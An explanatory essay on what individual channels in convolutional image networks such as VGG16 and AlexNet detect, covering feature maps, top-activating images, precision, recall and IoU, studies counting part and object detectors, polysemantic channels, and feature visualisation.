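# What individual convolutional channels detect, and how far it can be judged by eye

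## Channels, feature maps and the step from a picture to a role

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that turns an image into an answer, such as "beagle" or "bus", by passing it through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across its input and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. A training algorithm sets these numbers, adjusting them a little at a time until the network's answers mostly agree with the labels people gave a large collection of photographs. The people who built the network then know how often it is right without knowing what any particular filter does.

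One way to find out what a filter detects is to look at its feature map, a small map of where in the image it responded. Some of these maps are bright over eyes, wheels or grass. Concluding from a few photographs that the filter's role is to detect one of these things may well be correct in a given case, but the inference takes several steps, and each can fail on its own.

### How a filter produces a map

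VGG16 is a convenient example because its layout is regular. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) presented it in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* as one of several networks of increasing depth. VGG stands for the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, where both worked, and 16 is the number of layers with trainable weights. The first thirteen are convolutional, and the last three are "fully connected" layers that combine the convolutional output into scores for 1,000 categories. The categories and the 1.3 million training photographs come from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images.

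The input is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which a computer stores as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A filter in the first layer is a window three pixels wide and three high that reaches through all three grids, so it holds 27 numbers, or weights. At each position the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel value under it, adds up the products, adds a constant, and replaces the total by zero if it is negative. (This last operation goes by the name of ReLU, for rectified linear unit.) Then the window moves one pixel along and the calculation starts again. In symbols, the value of filter *k* at row *i* and column *j* is

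$$a_k(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_k(c,u,v)\, x_c(i+u,\, j+v)\Big)$$

where *x* is the input, *c* runs over its grids, *u* and *v* each run over −1, 0 and 1, *w* are the weights and *b* is the constant.

Suppose a 3×3 filter on a single grey-scale grid has +1 in its left column, 0 in the middle, −1 on the right, and no constant. Over a patch whose left column has brightness 9 and whose right column has brightness 1, it gives 27 − 3 = 24. Over an evenly lit patch it gives 0. Over the mirror image of the first patch it gives −24, which ReLU turns into 0. So this filter responds to vertical edges that are light on the left and dark on the right, and a person can see this from the weights alone.

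A filter applies the same weights at every position, so its outputs differ from place to place only because the image does. Arranged by position, these outputs form a grid called the filter's feature map. Each filter produces one map, so the 64 filters in VGG16's first layer produce 64 maps. A channel is a filter together with its output. Papers also call a channel a "filter", "unit" or "neuron", though some reserve "neuron" or "unit" for a single position in the map.

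The second layer takes those 64 maps as input instead of the three colour grids, so each of its filters has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. Filters in the last layers have 4,608. At some depth, reading the weights stops being useful. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, point out that first-layer filters are easy to view directly, as oriented edges and opposed colours, and that later layers are harder to understand. A weight in the thirteenth layer multiplies the output of a channel in the twelfth, and nobody knows what that channel responds to either, so people look at the channels' outputs instead of the weights.

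After every two or three convolutional layers, VGG16 halves the width and height of its maps. It does this by "max pooling", which divides each map into squares of two by two values and keeps only the largest value in each square. The convolutional layers between two pooling steps work at the same resolution and form a block.

| Block | Convolutional layers | Channels per layer | Channels in the block | Size of each map | Receptive field at the block's last layer |
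|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 128 | 224 × 224 | 5 pixels |
| 2 | 2 | 128 | 256 | 112 × 112 | 14 pixels |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | 768 | 56 × 56 | 40 pixels |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 1,536 | 28 × 28 | 92 pixels |
| 5 | 3 | 512 | 1,536 | 14 × 14 | 196 pixels |

The five blocks have 4,224 channels in total. Each layer of the last block turns one photograph into 512 maps of 14 by 14, or about 100,000 numbers in all.

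### How much of the image one value depends on

The table's last column gives the receptive field, which is the region of the input image that can affect one value of a feature map. A value in the first layer depends on a square of 3 by 3 pixels. Put a second layer of 3 by 3 filters on top and the square becomes 5 by 5. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general formula for a network with a single path from input to output:

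$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i<l} s_i$$

Here *k* is the width of a layer's window and *s* is its step, the distance the window moves each time. Pooling has a step of two, so the field grows faster in deeper layers. The same small convolution widens the field by 2 pixels in block 1 of VGG16 and by 32 in block 5, where neighbouring map values lie 16 image pixels apart. The field is 196 pixels wide at the last convolutional layer and 212 after the pooling layer that follows. A value near the middle of a 14 by 14 map can therefore depend on about three quarters of the photograph.

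The pixels in that region do not all count equally, because central pixels can reach the output by many routes through the layers and outer ones by only a few. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed mathematically for simplified networks, and then checked by experiment, that influence falls away from the centre in roughly a bell curve. In a plain stack of layers, the region with appreciable influence grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number. A high value in a map therefore most likely, but not necessarily, reflects something near the corresponding spot in the photograph, and the surroundings can raise or lower it.

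"Activation" can mean the value of a channel at one position or a single number that summarizes the channel's whole map for one image, usually the average or the maximum. The choice between average and maximum can change which images rank highest. Suppose one image's 14 by 14 map has four values of 10, over a small wheel, and zeros elsewhere. Its maximum is 10 and its average is about 0.2. A second image's map has the value 1 at every position, so its maximum and average are both 1. The first image ranks higher by maximum but lower by average.

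### Two simple ways of looking

The most direct method is to lay a channel's map over a photograph. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) describes how a viewing tool of the same name does this. The tool rescales the map using the lowest and highest values in the whole layer, then enlarges it to the size of the photograph by interpolation, which fills in the gaps between neighbouring values smoothly. It then converts the numbers to colours and blends the two pictures, 60 per cent map and 40 per cent photograph. One channel shown in the paper appears to pick out dogs' eyes.

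Some of what a viewer sees in such a picture comes from how the map is drawn. A 14 by 14 map has one value for every 16 by 16 square of pixels, so the soft outline that seems to follow the edge of a wheel comes mostly from interpolation. Brightness depends on how the values are rescaled. If the software stretches each map between its own lowest and highest values, rather than the layer's, a channel that barely responded looks as bright as one that responded strongly.

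The other method holds the channel fixed and varies the image. It collects the channel's top-activating images, which are the images in a dataset that produce its highest activations. Maji and Gan (2024) teach it to university students in three steps: pick a layer and a channel, run many images through the network while recording the channel's values, and display the patches that gave the highest values. In an early version, Girshick and colleagues treated a single unit "as if it were an object detector in its own right". They computed its activation on about 10 million image regions, sorted the regions, removed near-duplicates and showed the top 16. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, showed the top nine for each feature map. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) takes its top images from a pool of 200,000 and then identifies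 which part of each image produced the activation.

Sixteen pictures that all contain a wheel are stronger evidence that a channel responds to wheels than one overlay is, since the same coincidence is unlikely to occur sixteen times. But a search can only return images that are in the dataset. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) notes that the space of possible images is vast, so the dataset may lack many informative images that would activate the unit. Things that appear together in photographs also appear together in the results. Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives the example of a channel whose top images show a dog with a tennis ball, where the channel could be responding to the dog, the ball or both. Feature visualisation starts from random noise instead of photographs and adjusts the image step by step until it strongly activates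 the chosen part of the network, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe in *Feature Visualization* (2017).

### A typical reading by eye

MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, publishes a walkthrough for its users called *Visualize Activations of a Convolutional Neural Network*. It is a good example because it is careful in some places and quick in others. It uses SqueezeNet, another image classifier, and one photograph of a face.

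The walkthrough begins with the first layer, whose 64 maps fit on one screen in an eight-by-eight grid. Channel 22 is white where the photograph is red, so MathWorks reads it as activating on red. The channel with the largest value in the layer responds to edges that are light on the left and dark on the right, like the filter in the arithmetic above. Both readings are hard to dispute because a viewer can check them against the photograph point by point.

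MathWorks next examines a deeper layer with 48 channels (the last block of VGG16 has 32 times as many). It finds "too many images to investigate in detail" and turns to the more interesting ones. The most strongly activated channel is "possibly focusing on faces", and channels 14 and 47 "might be activating on eyes".

MathWorks then tests the guess about eyes, though many readings by eye are never tested. It uses a second photograph, of a face with one eye closed, and concludes that both channels activate on individual eyes and, to some degree, on the area around the mouth. This supports the guess only a little, because two photographs of faces cannot show whether the channels detect eyes, small dark shapes surrounded by skin, or some other feature of faces that other objects may also have. The response around the mouth is already evidence against labelling the channels simply "eye". MathWorks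 also tested these two channels because they looked promising in the grid, so we can infer little about the other 46 from their success.

MathWorks ends the walkthrough by claiming that the network "has learned that eyes are a useful feature to distinguish between classes of images", and that finding eyes could help it tell a leopard from a leopard-print rug. This may be true, but the exercise didn't test whether the network's answer depends on channel 14 or channel 47.

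Researchers and university teachers read maps in much the same way. Lecture slides from KTH (2017), the technical university in Stockholm, reproduce a well-known example from *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* by Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015). The example is a channel in the fifth convolutional layer whose 13 by 13 map responds to human and animal faces, although the training data had no category for faces. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) used a more elaborate picture than the raw map, showing which parts of a photograph raised or lowered the map's values on average. They still interpreted the results by inspecting a few images, and described one map as "mostly activated by the eyes of animals" and another as "looking mostly at the background".

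### Precision, recall and overlap

"This channel lights up on wheels" could mean that everything that activates the channel is a wheel, or that every wheel activates it. For example, somebody might label a channel "wheel" and record the highest value in its map for each of ten photographs.

| Photograph | Wheel in it? | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | yes | 9.1 |
| Car from the side | yes | 8.4 |
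| Wall clock | no | 7.7 |
| Lorry | yes | 6.9 |
| Dinner plate | no | 4.2 |
| Wheelchair | yes | 3.8 |
| Tractor behind a hedge | yes | 2.0 |
| Cat | no | 0.6 |
| Beach | no | 0.3 |
| Face | no | 0.0 |

If an activation above 5 counts as strong, four photographs activate the channel strongly, and three of them contain a wheel. Precision is the share of strongly activating inputs that show the concept, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Recall is the share of inputs showing the concept that activate the channel strongly, here 3 of the 5 photographs with wheels, or 0.6.

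Precision and recall both change with the threshold. At 8, only the bicycle and the car remain, so precision is 1 and recall drops to 0.4. At 3, precision is 0.67 and recall is 0.8. A viewer who sees just the two top-activating images in effect sees the precision at a threshold of 8, without the clock, the wheelchair or the tractor. Top-activating images cannot show recall, however many are viewed, because the wheels that the channel misses are by definition not among them.

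Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the probing dataset, the set of images used to record activations. Half of these ten photographs contain wheels, which is a high share. If we add ninety photographs without wheels, and the channel responds strongly to one in five of them, the same rate as for the five wheel-less photographs in the table, there are 18 more false alarms. Recall stays at 0.6 and precision falls from 0.75 to 3 out of 22, about 0.14, although the channel has not changed.

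Counting whole photographs doesn't show where in a picture a channel activates. In a picture of a car, for example, the strong activation can be on the windscreen. Intersection over union (IoU) compares regions by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. Suppose the car's wheels cover 12 squares of the 14 by 14 grid, the channel is strongly active on 10 squares, and 6 squares belong to both regions. Together the regions cover 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 squares, so the IoU is 6/16, or 0.375. IoU ranges from 0 for regions that don't overlap to 1 for identical regions.

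The formula that Molnar gives scores a channel on a whole dataset by dividing the total shared area over all images by the total combined area. The clock and the tractor each add to the denominator but not to the numerator, so false alarms and misses both lower the IoU. If P and R are precision and recall by area, then 1/IoU = 1/P + 1/R − 1, so IoU can never exceed the lower of the two. For the car, P is 6/10 and R is 6/12, which again gives an IoU of 0.375.

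### From "lights up on wheels" to "detects wheels"

Someone may see a channel activate on wheels and conclude that its role in the network is to detect wheels. This conclusion relies on five premises, which are mostly unstated.

1. The pictures show what drives the channel. Zeiler and Fergus found a map whose top nine image patches seemed to have little in common. Only when they traced the activations back to the pixels responsible did it emerge that the map responded to the grass behind the objects.

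2. Viewers read the pictures correctly. The same sixteen photographs might suggest "wheel" to one person and "circle", "spokes" or "vehicle" to others, and these labels make different predictions about the wall clock.

3. What holds for the strongest activations holds across the range. In the toy example it does not: the two highest values belong to wheels, and in the middle of the list a dinner plate outranks a wheelchair.

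4. The single channel is the right thing to name. Girshick and colleagues show a unit that fires on dog faces and also on arrays of dots, for which no single ordinary word will do. A concept can also be spread over several channels, as eyes seem to be over numbers 14 and 47 in the MathWorks example.

5. What a channel responds to tells us what it does for the output. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph of a car and watched both the most active map in the top convolutional layer and the network's answer. The map responded to lettering on the car, while the answer depended most on the wheel. To learn what a channel contributes one has to intervene on the channel itself, for instance by ablation, which sets its output to zero.

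## Evidence that channels respond to parts, objects and background

The belief that single channels detect parts of objects owes much to pictures that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2013. Their network had five convolutional layers and closely resembled AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet competition the year before. To show what caused an activation, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network backwards. Max pooling keeps a value but discards its position, so they recorded the positions during the forward pass and put each value back in its place on the way back. They then applied ReLU and the layer's flipped filters, and repeated these steps down to the pixels. The result looks like a fragment of the original photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out.

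They did this for the nine strongest activations of a random selection of feature maps. Maps in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and maps in the third to textures such as mesh, and to printed text. Some maps in the fourth layer responded to dogs' faces and others to birds' legs. Some in the fifth responded to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. The map that responded to grass was also in the fifth layer.

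The maps were selected at random, so they were probably not just the clearest ones in the network. But Zeiler and Fergus did not count how many maps had a recognisable subject, and the nine photographs per map show only its strongest responses. They used their sliding grey square on three photographs to check that the pictures identified the right region. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the most active fifth-layer map responded to the dog's face. When the square covered the face, both the map's activity and the network's probability for "pomeranian" fell.

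"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" tested whether a network keeps track of parts. It covered the same part, such as the left eye, in five frontal photographs of dogs and recorded which numbers in a layer rose and which fell. If the layer encodes left eyes consistently, the same numbers should rise and fall for every dog. In the fifth layer, the disagreement score between dogs was 0.067 to 0.079 for eyes and noses, compared with 0.107 for patches covered at random. So the layer as a whole carries some information about parts, though this could be spread over many channels without any one of them detecting an eye.

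### Counting units in a scene network and an object network

Bolei Zhou and colleagues at MIT made the earliest systematic count, in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They compared two networks with the same layout, essentially AlexNet's. One had learned to classify the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, and the other to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, from 2.4 million images in a collection called Places.

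Scenes are well suited to testing whether channels detect parts and objects, because the parts of a scene are easy to name. A bedroom contains a bed, a lamp and a window. A network that recognises faces may rely on some fragment of a face for which there is no word, which makes it hard to say whether a channel detects a "part". The scene network was also trained without object labels, so any channel that detects beds developed only because beds help to tell bedrooms from other places.

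Beds seem to help the scene network recognise bedrooms. Zhou and colleagues took photographs that the network classified correctly and repeatedly removed the region whose loss least lowered the score for the correct scene, until the network's answer changed. The bed remained in 87 per cent of bedrooms, and a bookcase in 96 per cent of bookstores. These results concern the whole network's answer, so to learn about single channels they needed to know which part of a photograph each one responds to.

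For each channel, the researchers took the images that activated it most from a pool of 200,000, roughly half objects and half scenes. They covered an 11-by-11-pixel square in one of these images, ran the image through the network and recorded how much the channel's activation changed. They repeated this with the square moved three pixels at a time, covering about 70 positions across and 70 down, which made about 5,000 altered copies of each image. Plotting the change at every position gave a map of which pixels mattered. They then lined up these maps on the point of strongest activation and averaged them over the channel's top images.

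The regions were much smaller than the receptive fields implied by the network's layout. In the last convolutional block of the scene network, they averaged 72 pixels wide, while the layout allows 195. (In the first block, the two figures were 18 and 19.) Zhou and colleagues could therefore show people only the region of each photograph that had activated the channel.

The people were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For each channel a worker saw the 60 top-activating images, cut down in this way, and did three things:

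- type in the theme that the images had in common, in any words;
- mark the images that did not fit it;
- assign the theme to one of six groups, namely simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes.

As a check, the task also included three images on which the channel had scored very low, and workers had to mark these as misfits before they could submit.

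A channel's precision is the share of its 60 images that fitted the theme. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 75 per cent, or 45 images, and about 60 per cent of the channels in each layer passed. That figure includes channels with themes such as "blue" or "horizontal lines", and it is about as high in the first layer as in the last, so it does not measure how many channels detect objects. The worker also chose the theme after seeing the images, which makes high precision easier to reach. The test covered only the top 60 of 200,000 images, or 0.03 per cent.

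In both networks, the early layers had more channels for simple elements and colours, and the later layers had more for objects and scenes. The scene network had more channels for whole objects, while the object network had more for parts of objects, most of them around the fourth layer. This fits the reasoning about scenes, since legs and heads are useful for recognising dogs, and beds are useful for recognising bedrooms.

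The last block of each network has 256 channels. In the scene network, 15 of them detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each a particular type. In the object network, 15 detected dogs and several more detected parts of dogs; ImageNet has many categories of animal. Zhou and colleagues asked whether the scene network had just learned the most common objects. Across object classes, the number of channels detecting an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often it appears in scenes, and of 0.84 with how often it is the most useful object for recognising a scene. They also compared some channels with 8,220 photographs in which people had outlined every object, and found that many channels' responses overlapped well with the objects they detected. This is better evidence than a channel's top images, because it also counts the objects the channel misses.

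The other 115 of the 256 channels in the scene network's last block did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that either training was incomplete or these channels represent textures or parts, but they don't decide between the two explanations.

### Testing channels against annotated parts

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, took a list of parts and asked whether the network has a detector for each, rather than asking what a given channel detects. They thought earlier claims about parts rested on casual inspection of a few images.

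Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues took their list of parts from PASCAL-Part, a dataset in which people have outlined the parts of objects. They dropped very small and very rare parts and merged some others, which left 105 parts, such as bicycle wheel, cat eye and horse ear, from 16 kinds of object. The network was a version of AlexNet trained first to classify ImageNet photographs and then to detect objects. To give it the best chance of detecting parts, they showed it photographs it had already seen in training, cropped to a single object.

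They turned each channel into a part detector by treating every local peak in its feature map as a detection, with the activation as its score. A receptive field in the fifth layer is a square that covers most of the object, so it would never match a cat's ear, even if the channel responded only to ears. They therefore fitted a linear formula for each pairing of channel and part, which predicts a box around the part. It calculates the box's centre, width and height from the position of the peak and the nine activations in and around it. This allows a channel to count as an ear detector if it always fires at the same place relative to the ear. A detection is correct if its box and the annotated box have an IoU of at least 0.4.

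The measure of success was average precision, which combines precision and recall in one number. The claims are sorted by strength, and the precision so far is recorded at each correct claim. Average precision is the mean of these values over all the annotated parts, counting zero for every part that the channel missed. False alarms near the top of the list lower the score most. The ten photographs in the wheel example above have wheels at ranks 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, so the precisions are 1, 1, 3/4, 4/6 and 5/7, and the average precision is about 0.83. The standard benchmark smooths the precision-recall curve slightly before averaging.

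One channel may respond to wheels seen from the side and another to wheels seen at an angle, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also tested combinations, pooling the detections of all the channels in a set. The 256 channels form 2²⁵⁶ possible sets, too many to try, so the researchers searched with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 200 random sets, keeps those with the best average precision, mixes and slightly alters them, and repeats this for 100 rounds. In the fifth layer, the best single channel for each part had a mean average precision of 19 per cent, and the best combination 24 per cent. Pooling the channels that did best individually did not help, because they tended to find the same wheels. Pooling all 256 gave only 9 per cent, because most channels added only false detections.

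The table gives average precision, in per cent, for some of the parts.

| Part | Best single channel, layer 1 | Best single channel, layer 5 | Best combination, layer 5 | Channels in that combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle body | 73 | 81 | 87 | 25 |
| Horse torso | 49 | 65 | 72 | 29 |
| Bicycle wheel | 14 | 57 | 63 | 16 |
| Cat head | 17 | 54 | 59 | 10 |
| Person's head | 7 | 58 | 58 | 1 |
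| Horse leg | 6 | 23 | 33 | 14 |
| Cat ear | 2 | 18 | 20 | 10 |
| Horse ear | 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Cat eye | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Mean of all 105 parts | 9 | 19 | 24 | 19 |

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as having a detector if the best combination of channels in the fifth layer exceeded 30 per cent, a threshold they call generous. Of the 105 parts, 34 passed. Large parts did better, but a few small ones that are very useful for recognising the object, such as wheels and people's heads, also did well. Eyes did badly in every layer. The best result for cat eye was 12 per cent, with three channels in the second layer. These results are low given how readily people find "eye channels" by looking at feature maps, although other networks may have better ones.

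Judging by the layer 1 column, even 34 may be too high in one respect. A first-layer filter in AlexNet covers 11 by 11 pixels and responds to edges and colours. It cannot detect a horse's torso, yet one such filter reaches 49 per cent on horse torsos, and another reaches 73 per cent on bottle bodies. This is probably because the photographs are cropped to the object and the box formula has learned where a torso usually lies, so almost any response inside the crop is enough. Passing the threshold is therefore weak evidence that a channel detects a large part. The evidence is much better for wheels and heads, because their scores are low in the first layer and rise steeply in later ones.

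Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also tried a more lenient criterion, which requires a combination of channels to find more than half of a part's annotated instances and ignores false alarms. By this criterion, 71 parts pass instead of 34. So for many parts, the network has channels that respond to the part but also to much else. The researchers call these channels weak detectors.

Other networks gave similar results. VGG16 with the same further training averaged 26 per cent in its last block and 13 per cent in block 3. Without the further training, its last block averaged 22 per cent. An AlexNet trained on scenes from the Places collection had only 18 per cent, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that scene networks have many channels for objects and fewer for their parts.

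### What people saw in the same channels

PASCAL-Part leaves out some parts, such as car door handles, so a channel that detects door handles would have failed every test so far. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which people judged all 256 channels of the fifth layer without a fixed list of parts.

For each channel and each of the 16 kinds of object, an annotator saw the ten photographs of that object with the highest activations, darkened except where the channel was active. The annotator answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the bright areas covered the same concept in at least seven of the ten. After a "yes", the annotator named the concept and classed it as a part, as background or as something else. Two experts shared the 4,096 questions. On the kinds of object that both judged, they gave the same type of answer 79 per cent of the time.

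| What the channel responded to | Share of channels, averaged over the 16 kinds of object |
|---|---|
| A part of the object | 7% |
| Background, such as grass, road or sky | 3% |
| Something else, such as a colour, a texture, a piece of a part or several parts together | 10% |
| Nothing systematic | 78% |

The background channels were consistent. A channel that responded to grass behind cows also responded to grass behind most other outdoor subjects. The part channels were less consistent. Some responded to wheels on several kinds of vehicle, but one responded to wheels in photographs of cars, legs in photographs of cows and paws in photographs of cats.

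A channel that responds to wheels, legs and paws is hard to label. Someone who had looked only at cars would have called it a wheel detector, and ten out of ten pictures might have fit that label. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it responds to several kinds of thing at once, possibly because of a more abstract pattern that people don't notice. Wheels, legs and paws are all found where an object meets the ground, so there may well be such a pattern. Testing this guess would require pictures of other things that stand on the ground, such as table legs and lamp bases.

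### Why the counts differ so much

Zhou and colleagues found a theme for about 60 per cent of channels, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a part for 7 per cent. Most of the difference comes from how the two groups counted.

The 7 per cent covers only parts. Zhou and colleagues accepted any theme, including colours and textures, so the comparable figure from the later experiment is 20 per cent. Zhou's workers also had to type in a theme for every channel, whereas the two experts could answer "no".

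The larger difference is that Zhou and colleagues drew a channel's top images from the whole collection, while Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues drew them separately from each kind of object. Suppose a channel responds to every wheel and to nothing else. Its top 60 images overall all show wheels, so it passes Zhou and colleagues' test. In Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' test, it counts as a part channel for bicycles, motorbikes, cars and buses, but as responding to nothing systematic for cats, bottles and potted plants. Even a layer made up entirely of such perfect detectors would have a low percentage of part channels for each kind of object.

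So most channels could respond to something that people can name, despite the 78 per cent figure. An average of 18 part channels for each of 16 kinds of object gives nearly 290 pairings, more than the 256 channels in the layer. If no channels were shared between kinds of object, there would be enough pairings for every channel to be a part channel for something. Some channels are shared, such as the wheel channels, so the true share of part channels is lower, but it could easily be several times 7 per cent.

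The choice of network probably matters less. About the same share of channels passed in Zhou and colleagues' object network as in their scene network, and the object network is closely related to the one Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used.

Both counts are affected by the problem with top images, but the 2016 experiments give an idea of its size because they evaluated the same layer of the same network in two ways. People looking at the top ten images found channels for 59 of the 105 annotated parts. Using average precision, which takes every instance and every false alarm into account, gave 34 parts, 24 of which people had also found. People missed the other ten mostly because of naming. They said "back" or "belly" where the dataset has "torso", and they did not regard the left side of a bus as a part. For the 35 parts that only people found, a channel looked convincing in the top images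 but did not detect the part reliably over the whole dataset, even with the box formula and the search for combinations.

That is more than half of the 59. Some of the 35 may have failed only because the boxes were not accurate enough, a serious problem for small parts. But the more lenient criterion showed that false alarms were common, and these don't show up when one looks only at the top images. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues think this may be why Zeiler and Fergus, who looked at a few strong activations, got the impression that channels correspond to parts. They add that the channels whose removal hurts recognition most are part channels far more often than the rest, so a person looking for important channels would tend to find good examples.

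### Newer networks

Both counts are now mainly of historical interest because AlexNet is small by later standards, and it may also be an unfavourable example. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) used an automatic method to count how many different concepts have a detector in the last convolutional layer of five network designs. ResNet, a much deeper network, had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Wider layers have more channels that could match a concept, though, and VGG had the most concepts relative to its number of channels. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) applied the same method to a ResNet and to ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design. In both, most of the channels that matched a concept matched objects or scenes.

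Channels do not always become easier to name with depth. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* goes through GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) layer by layer. Dogs' eyes appear in layer 4a, wheels in 4c and dogs' snouts in 4d. But channels that react to several unrelated concepts also begin to appear in 4d, and in 5b, the last of these layers, the synthetic images are mostly "nonsensical collages". In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted all 1,056 channels in the same network's early layers into families by hand. They found detectors for curves, small circles and eyes, and rudimentary ones for heads. Many channels in the fifth layer seemed to be on the way to detecting some part of an animal but still responded to a lot of other things. They say they investigated some channels thoroughly and many others for only a few minutes.

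*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports a more recent count by hand for CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with their captions. The researchers sampled 50 channels from the last convolutional layer of its image network. They judged 76 per cent to be interpretable and 18 per cent to respond to several distinct things, each of which made sense, and they could not interpret the remaining 6 per cent. They give a 95 per cent interval of 64 to 88 per cent for the first figure.

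This result is much more favourable than the one from 2016, but the criterion was looser. The researchers themselves judged each channel by looking at its responses to all kinds of images, and a channel could count as interpretable without detecting any particular object or part. For example, one of CLIP's channels responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man, to spiders and to the written word "spider", a combination that no list of parts includes.

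Goh and colleagues looked beyond the top images for at least one channel, which responds to Donald Trump. They hand-labelled about 650 images chosen to cover the channel's whole range of activations. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90 per cent of the images were related to Trump. At lower levels, the channel also responded to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. The label "Trump" is therefore accurate for strong activations but gradually becomes too narrow for weaker ones.

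Channels like the one for wheels, legs and paws also still occur. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) describe channel 1660 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, which responds strongly to digital clocks and to cauliflowers. They also approach a question the 2016 paper left open, whether such a channel responds to one hidden pattern or to two separate things, by measuring how much each channel in the preceding layer contributes to the response. If clocks and cauliflowers share a pattern, the same earlier channels should be responsible in both cases. For channel 1660, the similarity between the two sets of contributions was 0.47, where 1 would mean identical proportions. Hesse and colleagues had chosen to call a channel polysemantic if the similarity was below 0.5, so channel 1660 qualifies fairly narrowly by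 this measure, even though the pictures look like a clear case.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) describes channels with several unrelated meanings as frequent in modern networks. How frequent they are depends partly on the list of concepts used to describe them. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which has one meaning if the list contains "mammal" and two if it contains only species. Similarly, the channel from 2016 has two meanings instead of three if "leg" and "paw" count as one concept.

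## How well people read the pictures, and what reading them all would cost

Every count made by hand depends on people looking at pictures of a channel's responses and deciding what the pictures have in common. This works only if the pictures show what drives the channel and people read them correctly. Since 2020, researchers have tested both, mostly by asking people to predict how a channel will respond to images they haven't seen.

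When two things usually appear together, such as the dog and the tennis ball in Molnar's example, the photographs that most activate a channel can't show which of them it detects. Feature visualisation is meant to avoid this problem by building an image from scratch that contains only what raises the activation.

### Building an image that activates a channel

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced feature visualisation in 2009. Training holds the photographs fixed and adjusts the network's weights, whereas feature visualisation holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. It starts with random noise and repeats three steps:

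1. Run the image *x* through the network and average the channel's map, which gives a single number, *A*(*x*).
2. Calculate the gradient. For each number in the image, this is the rate at which *A* would change if that number rose slightly.
3. Shift every number in the image a little in the direction that raises *A*.

In symbols, with η for the size of the shift, one round is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, \nabla_x A(x_t)$$

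Without further measures, the resulting image activates the channel strongly but still looks like noise to a person, because the gradient treats each number separately and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. If changing one number by one brightness level changes the activation by 0.001, and these effects add up, then changing all the numbers by one level, each in the right direction, raises the activation by about 150. Nobody could see the change in the image. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, call such results adversarial patterns, a term from research on invisible changes to photographs that make a network give wrong answers.

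Researchers deal with this in two ways. They add a regulariser, which is a penalty for properties that natural images rarely have, such as large differences between neighbouring pixels. They also shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. A wheel still looks like a wheel when it moves by three pixels, but a fine pattern of noise no longer lines up with the filters it exploited. The method then looks for

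$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[A(\tau(x))\big] - \lambda R(x)$$

where τ is a random transformation, 𝔼 is the average over such transformations, *R* is the penalty and λ is its weight. The version in *Feature Visualization*, which later studies use most, also describes the image as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels, which damps very fine patterns. It can produce several images at once and reward them for differing from each other, so that a channel with two unrelated subjects has a chance of showing both.

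These additions make the images easier to recognise but harder to interpret as evidence about the channel, because a regulariser favours pictures that look natural to people, whether or not the channel responds most strongly to such pictures. The settings matter too. Researchers had tuned them for GoogLeNet, but Zimmermann and colleagues found that they didn't carry over to other networks, and that even two channels in the same layer sometimes needed different ones. They therefore searched for settings separately for each channel. Each attempt ran for at least 2,500 steps and took between two and 90 minutes on a graphics processor.

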